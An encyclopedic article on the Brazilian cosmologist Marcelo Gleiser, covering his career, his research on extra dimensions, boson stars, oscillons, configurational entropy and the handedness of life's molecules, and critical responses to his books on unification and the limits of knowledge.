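# Marcelo Gleiser: cosmologist, author and 2019 Templeton Prize laureate

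## How did Gleiser get from Rio de Janeiro to a professorship at Dartmouth?

Marcelo Gleiser (born in Rio de Janeiro on 19 March 1959) is a Brazilian theoretical physicist who has taught at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire since 1991. He works mainly on the physics of the early universe and also writes about science, philosophy and religion. In 2019 he became the first Latin American to win the Templeton Prize, which honours contributions to "affirming life's spiritual dimension", according to Physics Today's *Physicist Marcelo Gleiser wins 2019 Templeton Prize* (2019).

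### From chemical engineering to cosmology

According to the Templeton Prize's *Fact Sheet*, Gleiser entered the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro in 1977 to study chemical engineering, at his father's request, and moved two years later to physics at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio). There he read *The First Three Minutes*, a popular book by the American physicist Steven Weinberg about what happened just after the Big Bang. The book convinced him, according to the fact sheet, to go into both cosmology and high-energy physics. Describing the universe's first moments requires both subjects, because the universe was then so hot that particles collided at energies physicists otherwise observe only in accelerators or cosmic rays. Most of what Gleiser published over the next decade drew on both fields.

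Gleiser took his bachelor's degree at PUC-Rio in July 1981 and a master's at the Federal University a year later, under Francisco Antonio Doria, an early mentor. His master's thesis, "Gauge Field Copies and the Higgs Mechanism", dealt with the fields that carry forces and with the way particles get their mass. The Higgs mechanism works through a scalar field, a quantity that has a single value at every point of space and time, as temperature does. In the standard model, the accepted theory of particles, masses are proportional to the Higgs field's value in empty space, so they would change if that value did, according to *Time Variation of Fundamental Constants as a Probe of New Physics*. Nearly all of Gleiser's later physics involves scalar fields.

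### Extra dimensions at King's College London

Gleiser moved to King's College London in September 1982, where John G. Taylor supervised his doctorate. *Curriculum Vitae* (Gleiser, 2021) dates the degree to July 1986 and gives the thesis title as "Kaluza-Klein Cosmology".

The thesis belongs to the programme of unification, the attempt to describe the forces of nature as aspects of a single force or theory. Gravity is hard to include because Einstein's general relativity describes it as the curvature of space and time, and the other forces do not appear to work that way. In 1921 the German mathematician Theodor Kaluza found a way to describe electromagnetism in the same terms. He wrote Einstein's equations for a world with four dimensions of space instead of three, and electromagnetism emerged as gravity acting in the extra dimension, which nobody can see. The metric, the mathematical object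 that records distances and therefore curvature, has ten independent components in ordinary spacetime and fifteen in Kaluza's. Ten of the fifteen behave as ordinary gravity, four behave as the electromagnetic field, and the last is a scalar field that gives the size of the extra dimension at each point.

Theories with more dimensions can describe more forces. By the 1980s superstring theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, required ten dimensions, six more than the familiar four. *Cosmology and Extra Dimensions* (Kolb, 1986) surveyed what the extra dimensions might mean for the Big Bang. Edward Kolb, a cosmologist at Fermilab, the particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, soon became a regular co-author of Gleiser's.

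Extra dimensions can go unnoticed if they are small enough. In 1926 the Swedish physicist Oskar Klein proposed that the extra dimension closes on itself, like the way round a very thin tube. Kolb gives its expected size as roughly the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³³ centimetres, far smaller than anything an accelerator can probe. A particle moving round such a small circle behaves as a wave that has to fit the circumference, and even the longest wave that fits has an enormous energy. Nothing at ordinary energies can move that way, so matter behaves as if space had only three dimensions.

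But the three familiar dimensions were smaller in the early universe, and at the earliest time to which physicists can extrapolate, all the dimensions were about the same size. Kolb therefore asked why three dimensions are now some 61 powers of ten larger than the rest, instead of the usual question of why the rest are so small. If gravity sets the natural size of a dimension, the small ones need no special explanation.

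Einstein's equations allow the large dimensions to grow while the small ones shrink, even in empty space. In one solution that Kolb works through, with six extra dimensions, the three large ones grow as the 5/9 power of time while the six small ones shrink as its −1/9 power. But this shrinking never stops, and in these theories a change in the size of the extra dimensions changes the laws of physics we observe. The strength of gravity varies inversely with the volume of the extra space, so doubling the radius of six extra dimensions would make gravity 64 times weaker, and it would also change the strength of electromagnetism.

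That makes it possible to test the idea with evidence from the period in Weinberg's title. Nuclear reactions in the first minutes made most of the helium in the universe. The amount depended on the ratio of neutrons to protons, which depends on the small difference in mass between the two particles. Part of that difference is electromagnetic in origin. Kolb took helium to make up 24 per cent of ordinary matter by mass, give or take one percentage point. To produce that much, the radius of the extra dimensions must already have been within about 1 per cent of its present value in the Kaluza-Klein models, and within half a per cent in the superstring model. These limits assume a certain size for the electromagnetic share of the mass difference, but they would have to be badly off to leave much room for change. Gleiser and Taylor published two papers on this problem, in 1985 and 1986, about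 how the strengths of forces vary over time in Kaluza-Klein cosmologies.

Kolb and Slansky (1983) noted in *Dimensional Reduction in the Early Universe* that many theories with extra dimensions contain heavy particles that never decay. If the universe was ever hot enough to make them, some should have survived.

The extra dimensions therefore need something to keep their size fixed. Gleiser addressed this problem in *Stable compactifications*, a 1986 paper with Kolb, F. S. Accetta and R. Holman that Fermilab issued as a report. Compactification is the curling-up of a dimension. Theorists had hoped to balance Casimir energy, which quantum fluctuations produce in any closed space and which depends on the size of that space, against the energy of a field wrapped round the extra dimensions like the field of a magnetic monopole. With six extra dimensions, in Kolb's formulas, the Casimir energy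 falls off as the tenth power of the radius and the field's energy as the twelfth, so the two can cancel at some size.

The four physicists showed that this balance of forces is unstable, like a pencil standing on its point, so a slight disturbance sends the extra dimensions growing or collapsing. They then found a partial solution in ten-dimensional supergravity, a theory closely related to superstrings. Adding a condensate of fermions (the class of particles that includes electrons) to the wrapped field can make the balance stable for at least part of the range of conditions, without finely adjusted values. This was progress on a model but fell short of explaining the real world. Kolb's survey, from September of the same year, still describes the origin of the stabilising stress as unknown.

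Gleiser was also early in studying how superstrings would affect the Big Bang. In the standard picture, the temperature rises without limit going back in time. With strings, past a certain point, added energy produces heavier kinds of vibration instead of raising the temperature. *Thermodynamics of Superstrings at High-energy Densities* (1984) had argued for a maximum temperature in both of the main types of superstring theory then under study. Gleiser and Taylor's "Very Hot Superstrings" followed in 1985, and is probably the paper described in the fact sheet as one of the first on superstrings and the Big Bang. The Templeton Prize announcement (2019) placed all this work in his postdoctoral years, but his publication list has three papers on higher-dimensional cosmology from 1984, when he was still a student.

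### Fermilab and boson stars

Gleiser joined Fermilab's Theoretical Astrophysics Group in September 1986 and stayed for two years. He kept working on extra dimensions and began to study boson stars. Physicists have considered these hypothetical objects as a form of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity affects how galaxies move.

An ordinary star is a ball of hot gas whose pressure holds it up against its own weight. A boson star would be a lump of scalar field. Gravity pulls the field inwards, but the field resists confinement to a small space because it is a quantum wave. These two effects can balance, and the question, as with the extra dimensions, is whether the balance lasts.

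Gleiser studied the stability of boson stars with a method that the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar had developed for normal stars. The method uses equations to work out what happens to a star after a slight squeeze, applied equally from all sides. The star is stable if it pulsates about its original size and unstable if the disturbance grows. *Radial stability of spherical bosonic stars and critical points* (2024) credits Gleiser and Philippe Jetzer with the first studies of this kind for boson stars, in the 1980s. Both found that stability depends on the value of the field at the star's centre, but could estimate only an upper bound for the value at which instability begins.

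Gleiser published his own paper in 1988. A year later he and R. Watkins solved the pulsation equations numerically and found where the star changes from stable to unstable. As the field at the centre gets stronger, the star's mass rises to a maximum and then falls, and the change happens exactly at the maximum. White dwarfs and neutron stars have a similar kind of limiting mass.

*Boson stars driven to the brink of black hole formation*, a later simulation study, verified and extended the Gleiser–Watkins analysis. In the simulations, a pulse of a second field strikes a boson star and pushes it into a state very like one of the unstable stars. The star stays in that state for a while, then either scatters most of its mass or collapses into a black hole. Nobody has yet observed a boson star, so only the mathematics has been tested.

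### Santa Barbara and phase transitions

Gleiser was a postdoctoral fellow at the Institute for Theoretical Physics of the University of California, Santa Barbara, from September 1988 to August 1991. There his main interest shifted to phase transitions.

A phase transition is a change of a whole system from one state to another, as when water freezes. The early universe may have gone through several as it expanded and cooled, and in most models a scalar field is what changes state. The field's energy depends on its value, and the field tends to settle at the value where its energy is lowest. In a very hot universe, that value is typically zero. As the temperature drops, another value comes to have lower energy, and the field moves there. Particles that interact with the field then acquire mass, and forces that had behaved alike begin to behave differently. Physicists call this symmetry breaking.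 If the forces are unified at high energy, such transitions would explain why they look so different today.

The change can be smooth or abrupt. It is abrupt when an energy barrier separates the old low point from the new one. The field can then stay at its old value well after the new one has become energetically favorable, much as very pure water can remain liquid below its freezing point. This is called metastability. The field leaves this state by forming bubbles in which it has crossed to its new value. The crossing releases energy in proportion to the bubble's volume, but forming the wall takes energy in proportion to its area. A small bubble shrinks because its wall takes more energy than its interior releases. Bubbles above a critical size grow, eventually merging and converting all of space.

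Gleiser published "Metastability in the Early Universe" in 1990. The following year he published a paper with Kolb and Watkins on transitions in which the bubbles are too small to grow. Most cosmologists had concentrated on large bubbles. His interest in small ones led him by 1994 to oscillons, lumps of field energy that last far longer than a simple estimate predicts. In the first half of 1992, by then on the Dartmouth faculty, he returned to Santa Barbara to coordinate a six-month programme on cosmological phase transitions, which suggests that other specialists already saw him as one of the field's organisers. According to the fact sheet, his later doubts about "theories of everything" grew out of the ideas about symmetry breaking and stability that he took up in these years.

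### Dartmouth

Gleiser became assistant professor of physics and astronomy at Dartmouth in September 1991, at 32. He was promoted to associate professor in July 1995 and to full professor in July 1998. A few months later he received a named chair, the Appleton Professorship of Natural Philosophy (the old name for physics). The chair almost certainly dates from 1998, the year given in both Gleiser's own record, which specifies October, and the Templeton Prize sheet, though some biographies say 1999.

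In 1994 Gleiser won a Presidential Faculty Fellows Award, which the White House and the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, gave to academics early in their careers. His award was worth $500,000 over five years, from September 1994 to August 1999. His previous grant from the foundation, for work on cosmological phase transitions, was worth $63,000 over three years.

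The American Physical Society elected Gleiser a fellow in 1999 for his contributions to early-universe cosmology, and he served as a general councillor of the society from 2013 to 2016. In 2011, PUC-Rio named him a distinguished alumnus and the Brazilian Academy of Philosophy made him a permanent member. He received honorary doctorates from two Brazilian universities, the Pontifical Catholic University of Paraná in 2019 and the State University of Maranhão in 2020. By 2021, thirteen students had completed doctorates under him. One of his undergraduates, David Kaiser, won the American Physical Society's Apker Award for student research with a 1993 thesis on the Higgs field and cosmology.

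Gleiser was still at Dartmouth in late 2026, when Strainchamps (2026) introduced him as a theoretical physicist there in *Can Science Be Sacred?*, a podcast episode of 21 November. Dartmouth's directory page, *Marcelo Gleiser*, lists him as professor of physics and astronomy, holder of the Appleton chair and director of the Institute for Cross-Disciplinary Engagement. These titles are a little less certain because the page is partly out of date, still listing *The Blind Spot*, a book published in March 2024, as work in progress.

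## What did his research in physics find?

Gleiser's best-known work in physics is on oscillons, which are long-lived lumps of field energy. He came to them through his research on small bubbles with Edward Kolb and Richard Watkins. Some oscillons last hundreds of times longer than the simple estimate predicts.

### Bubbles too small to grow

The 1991 paper by Gleiser, Kolb and Watkins examined weak phase transitions, in which the energy barrier between the old state and the new one is low. The usual account considers only bubbles of the new state that are above the critical size. The three physicists argued that in a weak transition, heat would also keep producing subcritical bubbles, which are too small to grow. With enough of them, the two states would be mixed before the universe had cooled to the transition temperature. That would be a problem for one popular explanation of why the universe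 holds more matter than antimatter, because it requires large bubbles growing in a uniform background.

Other physicists questioned the estimate because it ignored the fact that bubbles shrink, and bubbles that vanish quickly fill less space. Gleiser and Graciela Gelmini then accounted for the shrinking and still found substantial mixing in sufficiently weak transitions. But they assumed that every bubble shrinks at a constant speed, which Copeland, Gleiser and Müller (1995), in *Oscillons*, considered too crude.

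Derrick's theorem, from 1964, gave physicists a reason to expect nothing interesting from a single real scalar field in three dimensions, because it rules out static lumps. The energy of a lump at rest has two parts. One comes from the field's variation from place to place and grows in proportion to the lump's radius. The other comes from the field being away from its lowest-energy value and grows as the radius cubed. Both parts fall as the lump shrinks, so it cannot stay at rest at any size. Theorists usually get round this by adding a second field, or by using a complex field with a conserved charge, which gives lumps called Q-balls. The theorem does not cover lumps that change with time, and few people had studied those.

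### How an oscillon forms and dies

The simplest setting is a double-well potential, an energy curve with two low points, so that the field can settle at either of two values:

V(φ) = (λ/4)(φ² − m²/λ)²

Here φ is the field, m is a mass that sets the scale, and λ measures how strongly the field acts on itself. The low points lie at φ = ±m/√λ and have equal energy. A bubble therefore gains nothing by growing, and all bubbles eventually disappear. The field obeys the equation of motion

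∂²φ/∂t² − ∇²φ = −dV/dφ

so its acceleration at any point depends on the pull of the field nearby and on the slope of the energy curve. With lengths and times in units of 1/m and the field in units of m/√λ, the right-hand side becomes Φ − Φ³ and the low points sit at −1 and +1. The cubic term is what matters. Without it, waves pass through one another unaffected and any lump spreads out. With it, they can exchange energy.

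In *Pseudo-Stable Bubbles*, a short paper posted in 1993 and published in 1994, Gleiser solved this equation by computer for spherical bubbles that start at rest. In a typical run the field is +1 at the centre and falls along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve to −1 outside. He tracked how much energy remained inside a sphere around the bubble.

Small bubbles radiated their energy away. Larger ones went through three stages. They first shrank quickly and shed much of their energy. They then settled into a state about 3/m across, in which the field at the centre swung rapidly back and forth while almost no energy escaped. After a time of roughly 1,000/m to 10,000/m, the swings weakened and the remaining energy quickly radiated away.

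Copeland and his co-authors studied the conditions in more detail and found that Gaussian bubbles became oscillons if their initial radius was between about 2.4 and 4.5, in units of 1/m. Their energy settled near 43 m/λ whatever the starting radius. Gleiser had first estimated about 50 m/λ, and had also reported a long-lived state from a Gaussian bubble of radius 8, well above the later limit. The 1995 paper left open why there was an upper limit.

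It did explain the lower limit. In the simulations an oscillon's radius R hardly changes, so the three physicists held it fixed and followed only the height q of the bell curve. A small disturbance of that height then has a squared frequency of

ω² = 3√2 q² − (8√6/3) q + 2 + 3/R²

If ω² is positive, the disturbance oscillates. If it is negative, the disturbance grows and drives the bubble into the oscillon state. The lowest possible value of ω² is about −0.514 + 3/R², which is negative only for R above 2.42. The threshold in the simulations was 2.4.

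The same calculation explains why an oscillon ends suddenly. It constantly leaks a little energy, so its swings slowly get smaller. Eventually they no longer reach the range where ω² is negative. The cubic term then hardly matters, and the lump disperses as an ordinary wave would.

The oscillon lasts so long before that largely because its frequency is low. Free waves in this field have a frequency of at least √2, or about 1.41, in units of m. The oscillon's basic frequency is about 1.37, slightly too low to produce such waves directly, so energy can escape only through weaker, indirect effects. Copeland and his colleagues also found that the longest-lived oscillons were those whose different kinds of energy stayed closest to a steady average balance, but they could not derive a formula for the lifetime.

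In their record case, a bubble with an initial radius R₀ of 2.86 formed an oscillon that lasted about 7,400. By contrast, in the linear theory, which leaves out the cubic term, the oscillation at the centre of a Gaussian bubble falls to 1/e (about 37 per cent) of its initial size in a time of 1.18 R₀², or about 10 for the same radius.

The second number is more than 700 times the first, but they aren't quite comparable, since the first measures a partial fading and the second measures the whole life up to the final collapse. But the linear formula also predicts that by a time of 7,400 the oscillation would have fallen to less than a forty-thousandth of its starting size, while the oscillon was only then breaking up.

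To judge whether oscillons' long lifetimes would have mattered in the early universe, Copeland and his colleagues compared them with the age of the universe at the time of the transition. At the very high energies where the forces may unify, the two are comparable, so a subcritical bubble might survive until cooling made it large enough to grow. At the lower energies where the Higgs field took its present value, a single oscillon would last a negligible fraction of the universe's age, and only large numbers of them could have an effect. These conclusions were provisional because the 1995 simulations followed isolated, perfectly spherical bubbles, without the hot plasma or the other fields that a real transition would involve.

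### Who discovered oscillons?

I. L. Bogolubsky and V. G. Makhankov found oscillons in simulations in the mid-1970s and called these long-lived states "pulsons". Gleiser cited their work in his first paper on the subject, and the 1995 paper describes their results as "rediscovered and refined by one of us". Dartmouth and the Templeton Foundation are therefore too generous in saying that Gleiser "co-discovered" oscillons in 1994.

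Gleiser also suggested the new name, in a parenthesis in *Pseudo-Stable Bubbles*, and the 1995 paper gives the reason. Bogolubsky and Makhankov had stressed the pulsation by which the bubble was supposed to radiate its energy. Gleiser found that the radius barely pulsates during the long middle stage and that the striking feature is the rapid oscillation at the centre.

He substantially refined the earlier work by measuring the lifetimes more accurately, testing the lumps against small radial disturbances, and showing that they also form when one well is deeper than the other, which is the case that matters for most bubble-forming transitions. The earlier discovery had attracted little attention, and researchers who had recently studied bubbles in the same potential had overlooked it. It is fair to say that he rediscovered the lumps, named them and connected them with cosmology.

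### What physicists have made of oscillons since

Later researchers found that oscillons are common, appearing in models with other kinds of field, including the standard model of particle physics. In simulations, they often hold much of the energy for a while after violent events such as reheating, when the field that drove inflation (the universe's very early burst of rapid expansion) turned its energy into particles. Some theorists have proposed oscillons as dark matter, or as a step in the formation of black holes in the early universe.

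Almost all of these simulations treat the field classically, but two earlier calculations found that quantum effects make an oscillon radiate strongly. Dividing its energy by the radiated power gave a lifetime so short that, in many models, oscillons would be irrelevant to the real world.

In *Quantum Oscillons are Long-Lived* (December 2025), Evslin, Slawińska and colleagues accept the earlier calculations but reject the conclusion. The earlier work assumed a coherent state, the quantum state that most closely resembles a classical wave. A "squeezed" state, whose quantum uncertainty is distributed differently, has less energy and emits no radiation in the leading approximation. The strong radiation would then be a short burst as the oscillon settles into the squeezed state, and dividing the oscillon's total energy by the power of that burst would greatly underestimate its lifetime.

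An earlier calculation supports the argument, as it found the same kind of temporary burst in kinks, which are simpler objects. However, Evslin and colleagues worked with broad, low oscillons in one dimension of space. They give reasons to expect the same behaviour from the three-dimensional oscillons of cosmology, but not a full calculation. They have answered the strongest objection to quantum oscillons in principle, but the lifetime of a realistic one is still unknown.

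### Configurational entropy

From 2011 Gleiser looked for a general way to measure how ordered such lumps are. He and his student Nikitas Stamatopoulos proposed configurational entropy, a measure, taken from information theory, of how complex a physical system's spatial shape is.

Gleiser and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Entropic Measure for Localized Energy Configurations*, start by breaking a shape down into waves, much as one can break a musical chord into notes. If F(k) is the strength of the wave with wavenumber k, then that wave's share of the total is

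f(k) = |F(k)|² / ∫ |F(k)|² dᵈk

where d is the number of dimensions. Dividing every share by the largest one gives f̃(k), and the configurational entropy is

S = −∫ f̃(k) ln f̃(k) dᵈk

The formula follows Claude Shannon's measure of information. In the simpler version for a finite set of waves, a shape made of a single wave has zero entropy, and one made of N equally strong waves has the maximum, ln N.

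Their first test used the kink, a one-dimensional solution in which the field passes from one low point of the double well to the other. The exact kink has an entropy of 1.217. Three approximate versions had entropies of 1.309, 1.746 and 2.412, and those with higher entropy also had larger errors in energy. For a different potential, however, one approximation had a lower entropy than the exact solution, so Gleiser and Stamatopoulos ranked the approximations by how far their entropy was from the exact value, in either direction.

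A year later, Gleiser and Stamatopoulos (2012) applied the idea to oscillons in *Information Content of Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking*. They filled a grid of 256 × 256 × 256 points with a field in random thermal motion, then suddenly changed its energy curve from one well to two. Oscillons appeared all over the grid at almost the same time. Nobody had put in spherical bubbles by hand, so the result eases one of the doubts about the 1995 simulations.

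They tracked the process with a relative entropy, ∫ f ln(f/g) d³k, which compares the shares f at a given moment with the shares g in the original thermal state. It rose and fell with the number of oscillons, and both peaked at a time of 44/m in the main example. The match held when they averaged 15 runs at each temperature, and weakened only near the highest temperatures, where the formula for the thermal state was becoming inaccurate.

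The boldest use of the measure was to predict when a star becomes unstable. A white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun, can be modelled with its pressure proportional to its density raised to a power γ. This power is 5/3 for light white dwarfs and 4/3 for the heaviest possible ones, which are at the Chandrasekhar limit, the mass above which the star cannot support itself. Gleiser and Sowinski (2013), in *Information-Entropic Stability Bound for Compact Objects*, found that the entropy reaches its maximum close to this limit. They found the same for Q-balls, where the maximum was within 3 per cent of the edge of stability. They acknowledged that they had no proof of a connection.

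In *Stability Bounds on Compact Astrophysical Objects from Information-Entropic Measure*, Gleiser and Jiang (2015) put the white-dwarf maximum at γ = 1.316. The exact value is 1.333, so their limiting mass is 3.73 per cent too high. They then extended the method to neutron stars and to boson stars, which Gleiser had studied in the 1980s, and again reported agreement within a few per cent. For neutron stars, however, the sign of instability was a minimum in the ratio of entropy to central density as that density increased.

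Gleiser and Jiang used a very simple model of a neutron star, a gas of neutrons that exert no nuclear forces on one another. Koliogiannis, Tsalis and colleagues (2022), in *Configurational entropy as a probe of the stability condition of compact objects*, repeated the test with a large set of realistic models of dense matter. In some of these models the entropy had no minimum. In the rest, the minimum lay at far higher densities than the point of instability, among stars that were already unstable. The minimum came close to the point of instability only for the simple neutron gas that Gleiser and Jiang had used.

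The method also failed for stars made of quarks. For hybrid stars, in which the matter changes state deep inside, one minimum fell within 2 per cent of a stability point, but Koliogiannis and colleagues regarded that minimum as an artificial product of the jump in density where the matter changes state. They concluded that the method is mainly qualitative. However, a follow-up, *Configurational entropy and stability conditions of fermion and boson stars* (2024), found a strong correlation for stars made of a single kind of particle, with an accuracy that depends slightly on how strongly the particles interact.

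Another weakness of the method is that it saves little work, even where it gives the right answer. To calculate the entropy, one must first work out the density throughout the star for a series of central densities. Adding up the density gives the star's mass, and the point where the mass stops rising is already the standard sign of instability. The method would be valuable if it revealed a deeper link between shape and stability, but nobody has yet proved that there is one.

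### Why life's molecules share one handedness

Gleiser also applied the physics of phase transitions to a problem in the origin of life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Ordinary laboratory synthesis makes both forms in equal amounts, but living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. This asymmetry later became one of the main examples in his books.

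In *Punctuated Chirality*, Gleiser, Thorarinson and Walker (2008) proposed that a series of accidents in the early Earth's environment determined the handedness of life's molecules. They started from an existing model in which short chains of molecules grow by adding units of their own hand, stop growing properly when a unit of the other hand attaches, and help produce more units of their own hand. A small initial excess of either hand can therefore keep growing. In a simulated shallow pool about two metres across, left-handed and right-handed regions formed with thin walls between them, as in a field divided between two wells.

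In 62 per cent of the runs, one hand soon took over the pool without any outside disturbance. In the rest, the two hands reached a near-standstill. The three researchers disturbed 100 of these deadlocked pools with random noise, representing events such as volcanic eruptions or meteorite impacts. Strong disturbances that lasted longer than about six weeks often broke the deadlock and left a single hand. They could even reverse the handedness of a pool that one hand had already taken over.

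If so, the left-handedness of our amino acids is an accident. In rival explanations, polarised ultraviolet light from a nearby star-forming region would have favoured the same hand throughout the solar system, or the slight asymmetry of the weak nuclear force would favour it throughout the universe. Gleiser and colleagues predict instead that a large enough sample of worlds with life would show both hands equally often. *Life's Chirality From Prebiotic Environments* (2012) restated the proposal with the same kind of simulation.

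No such sample exists, so the prediction cannot be tested yet. The model is also very simplified, since it cuts the chains down to two units and uses random noise as a crude substitute for a volcano. At the time, chemists knew of only one real reaction that amplifies one hand in this way. The simulations make it plausible that violent events could have reset life's handedness, but do not establish that they did.

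### Recent papers

Two papers from 2023 apply ideas about information to living things. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, including Gleiser (2023), studied simulated foragers that use a sensor to find food. They wanted to separate information that matters to a creature from information that is merely present. They counted information as mattering if the forager needs it to stay alive, and measured survival by the forager's expected lifetime.

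The other paper applies the wave shares of configurational entropy to the light of distant planets. When a planet passes in front of its star, gases in its atmosphere absorb particular wavelengths of starlight. In *An Information Theory Approach to Identifying Signs of Life on Transiting Planets*, Vannah, Gleiser and Kaltenegger (2023) treated each wavelength's share of this absorption like a wave's share of a shape, and calculated how far a planet's whole spectrum differs from the Earth's. They tried this on simulated Earth-like planets around eight types of star, with atmospheres like the Earth's today, 0.8 billion years ago and 2 billion years ago.

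As expected, planets with a modern atmosphere generally scored closest to the Earth. A wavelength-by-wavelength version of the measure also showed changes in methane, oxygen and ozone, which together can be a sign of life. But a young planet around one star could get the same overall score as an older planet around another, so astronomers would have to compare each planet with a model Earth orbiting a similar star. The scores also depend on the quality of the data and can only rank planets. Because the Earth is the standard, a planet with a very different kind of life could rank low.

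## What do his books argue, and how have critics answered?

Gleiser conceived his first book, *The Dancing Universe* (1997), as a textbook for Dartmouth students outside the sciences, according to the Templeton Prize announcement. It traces the philosophical and religious roots of scientific thinking from creation myths to the Big Bang, and it won Brazil's Jabuti Award for literature. His later books take a more critical view of the same history. They argue that if physics inherited some of its ideals from religion, physicists may hold those ideals for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

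### Symmetry and the final theory

*A Tear at the Edge of Creation* (2010) applies that suspicion to unification, which Gleiser had pursued as a student. A short Publishers Weekly review quotes him describing himself as a former "true believer in unification". The review traces his change of mind partly to the 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which implied that dark matter and dark energy make up about 96 per cent of everything.

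A symmetry in physics is a change that makes no difference to the laws. Turning a laboratory to face another way, for example, does not alter the result of an experiment inside it. Theorists have usually tried to unify forces by looking for larger symmetries that cover more of them. Gleiser thinks they have mistaken a useful tool for a principle of nature. He restated this argument for the paperback edition in Public Radio East's *Imperfection Makes The Universe Beautiful* (2013).

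Part of Gleiser's case is that no experiment can show that a symmetry holds exactly, because every instrument has limited precision. The rest concerns how far physicists have succeeded in unifying the forces. They often describe electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force as one "electroweak" force, and at high energies the two behave alike. But the theory still needs two coupling constants, the numbers that set how strong each force is, and Gleiser says a true unification would need only one. Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed a theory of that kind in the mid-1970s, a "grand unified theory" that adds the strong nuclear force. Its simplest versions predict that protons decay, but decades of searches with underground detectors have found no such decay.

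Theorists then added supersymmetry, which predicts many new particles, so that the strengths of the three forces would meet at one value. Gleiser wrote in 2013 that the Large Hadron Collider had found none of these particles and that most of the simpler supersymmetric models had been ruled out. He took this as a sign that the predictions in *A Tear* had held.

These failures are strong evidence against the theories physicists have tested, but weaker evidence against unification in general, because the three forces would merge at energies roughly a trillion times higher than the collider reaches.

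The argument from measurement is weaker. A measurement too coarse to prove a symmetry perfect cannot prove it imperfect either. Some symmetries also do more than summarise data. The standard model relies on gauge symmetries, which allow certain quantities to be redefined independently at every point of space without changing any prediction. Adding terms that simply break these symmetries generally makes the theory give probabilities that do not add up to one. Gleiser's essay suggests a reply. He warns there that confusing models with reality "is a serious mistake", and the need for gauge symmetry might be a fact about the model alone. The dispute is then about whether the internal requirements of a very successful model tell us anything about nature, which better data will not settle.

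The positive half of the book is about the asymmetries we depend on. Matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact, so a universe with equal amounts of both would contain little but radiation. Life uses molecules of one handedness, the subject of Gleiser's simulations. All this is sound, but it does not favour lopsided laws over symmetrical ones. The double-well potential in his own research is symmetrical, and the result is lopsided because the field has to settle on one side.

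Lee Smolin, a physicist at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, reviewed the book in American Scientist (2010). He had already published *The Trouble with Physics* and was a sympathetic reader. He noted that experiments quickly falsified the first grand unified theories and that nobody knows how to test the later ones. He said that most particle theorists still expect further unification. Smolin did not endorse Gleiser's thesis, but suspected that Gleiser was "less wrong" than colleagues who carry on as before.

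Smolin also reports Gleiser's view that faith in beautiful equations is left over from monotheism. This may be historically accurate, but the faith's religious origin does not show that it is mistaken. Johannes Kepler, for example, found three correct laws of planetary motion while looking for a divine harmony in the heavens.

In *A Tear*, Gleiser concludes that "a final unification is forever beyond our reach". Forty years of failed searches cannot establish that unification will never be found, so he needed a more general argument.

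### Which limits to knowledge are permanent?

The title of Gleiser's *The Island of Knowledge* (2014) compares what we know to an island in a sea of the unknown. Farnam Street's *The Island of Knowledge* quotes the book's central sentence: "As the Island of Knowledge grows, so do the shores of our ignorance". The image explains why answers bring new questions, but it also implies that each new piece of knowledge brings fewer new questions than the last, because a round island with four times the land has only twice the coast.

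Gleiser's argument against a final theory does not depend on the metaphor. We learn about nature only by measuring it, he argues, and every instrument has a limited range. A better one may reveal a force or particle that nobody suspected, so we can never be certain that our list is complete. Gleiser concludes that final theories are "incompatible with the scientific method". John Gribbin, an astrophysicist and science writer, quotes the argument in his *Wall Street Journal* review of *The Island of Knowledge*, which he also posted on Goodreads.

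The steps establish that nobody could ever certify a theory as final, but not that nobody could find one. Any particular gap is a practical one that a better instrument may close, but no instrument can rule out a further gap. Physicists might therefore write down the correct and complete laws and never be sure of them, just as they can't be sure of any other law they use.

The other limits in the book are of several kinds, and they have different consequences.

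If relativity is right, the cosmic horizon limits what we can observe even in principle, however good our telescopes. Light has a finite speed and the universe a finite age, so light from sufficiently distant regions has not yet reached us. Because the expansion is accelerating, much of it never will. But the horizon mainly hides particular facts, such as whether space goes on for ever. If the laws of physics are the same everywhere, we can still study them here.

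There may sometimes be indirect evidence of what lies outside. In some versions of inflation, our universe is one bubble among many, and a collision with another bubble would have left a faint ring in the background radiation from the early universe. According to Gribbin, Gleiser expected the Planck satellite to settle the question "by mid-2015". Planck's maps have shown no convincing sign of a collision, but other bubbles could exist without ever having touched ours.

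The uncertainty principle is also a limit in principle. It says that the spread in a particle's position, Δx, and the spread in its momentum, Δp, must satisfy

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2

where ħ is a very small constant of nature. Pinning down the position more tightly therefore makes the momentum less definite. Whether this is ignorance depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. On the usual reading a particle has no exact position and momentum at the same time, so there is nothing there that we fail to know. On a rival reading, which David Bohm developed, the particle always has an exact position, and nature keeps us from learning enough to predict its path. Only the second reading gives Gleiser a hidden truth.

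Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets a permanent limit on proof. If a set of axioms is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic and could be listed by a machine, there are true statements about numbers that those axioms cannot prove. This doesn't exclude a final theory of physics, because the fundamental laws could fit on one page while some questions about their consequences remained undecidable.

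The last limits are those of the human mind. A dog cannot learn calculus, and perhaps we are similarly unable to understand something else, such as consciousness. This is a conjecture about our brains that no theorem or physical law supports. Gribbin found the section on mind and matter the weakest of the book's three parts.

The book makes a strong case that some facts will stay out of reach and that scientists will never be able to declare science finished, but a weaker case against a final theory. Gribbin, who liked the book very much, valued it as an answer to *The End of Science* (1996), in which the journalist John Horgan argued that the era of great discoveries was over.

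The cosmologist Joel Primack (2015) was less persuaded in his review of *The Island of Knowledge*. Gleiser had written that expansion would carry the galaxies we now see out of view in one or two trillion years. Primack corrected this to about 150 billion years, if dark energy is constant, though the correction does not affect Gleiser's argument. Primack's larger objection was that research in a field typically speeds up, slows down and then speeds up again when a new technique arrives from a neighbouring field. Computers, particle accelerators and telescopes have kept improving in this way, he argued, so it is hard to foresee any fundamental limit. He thought the more immediate danger was that governments would stop funding research.

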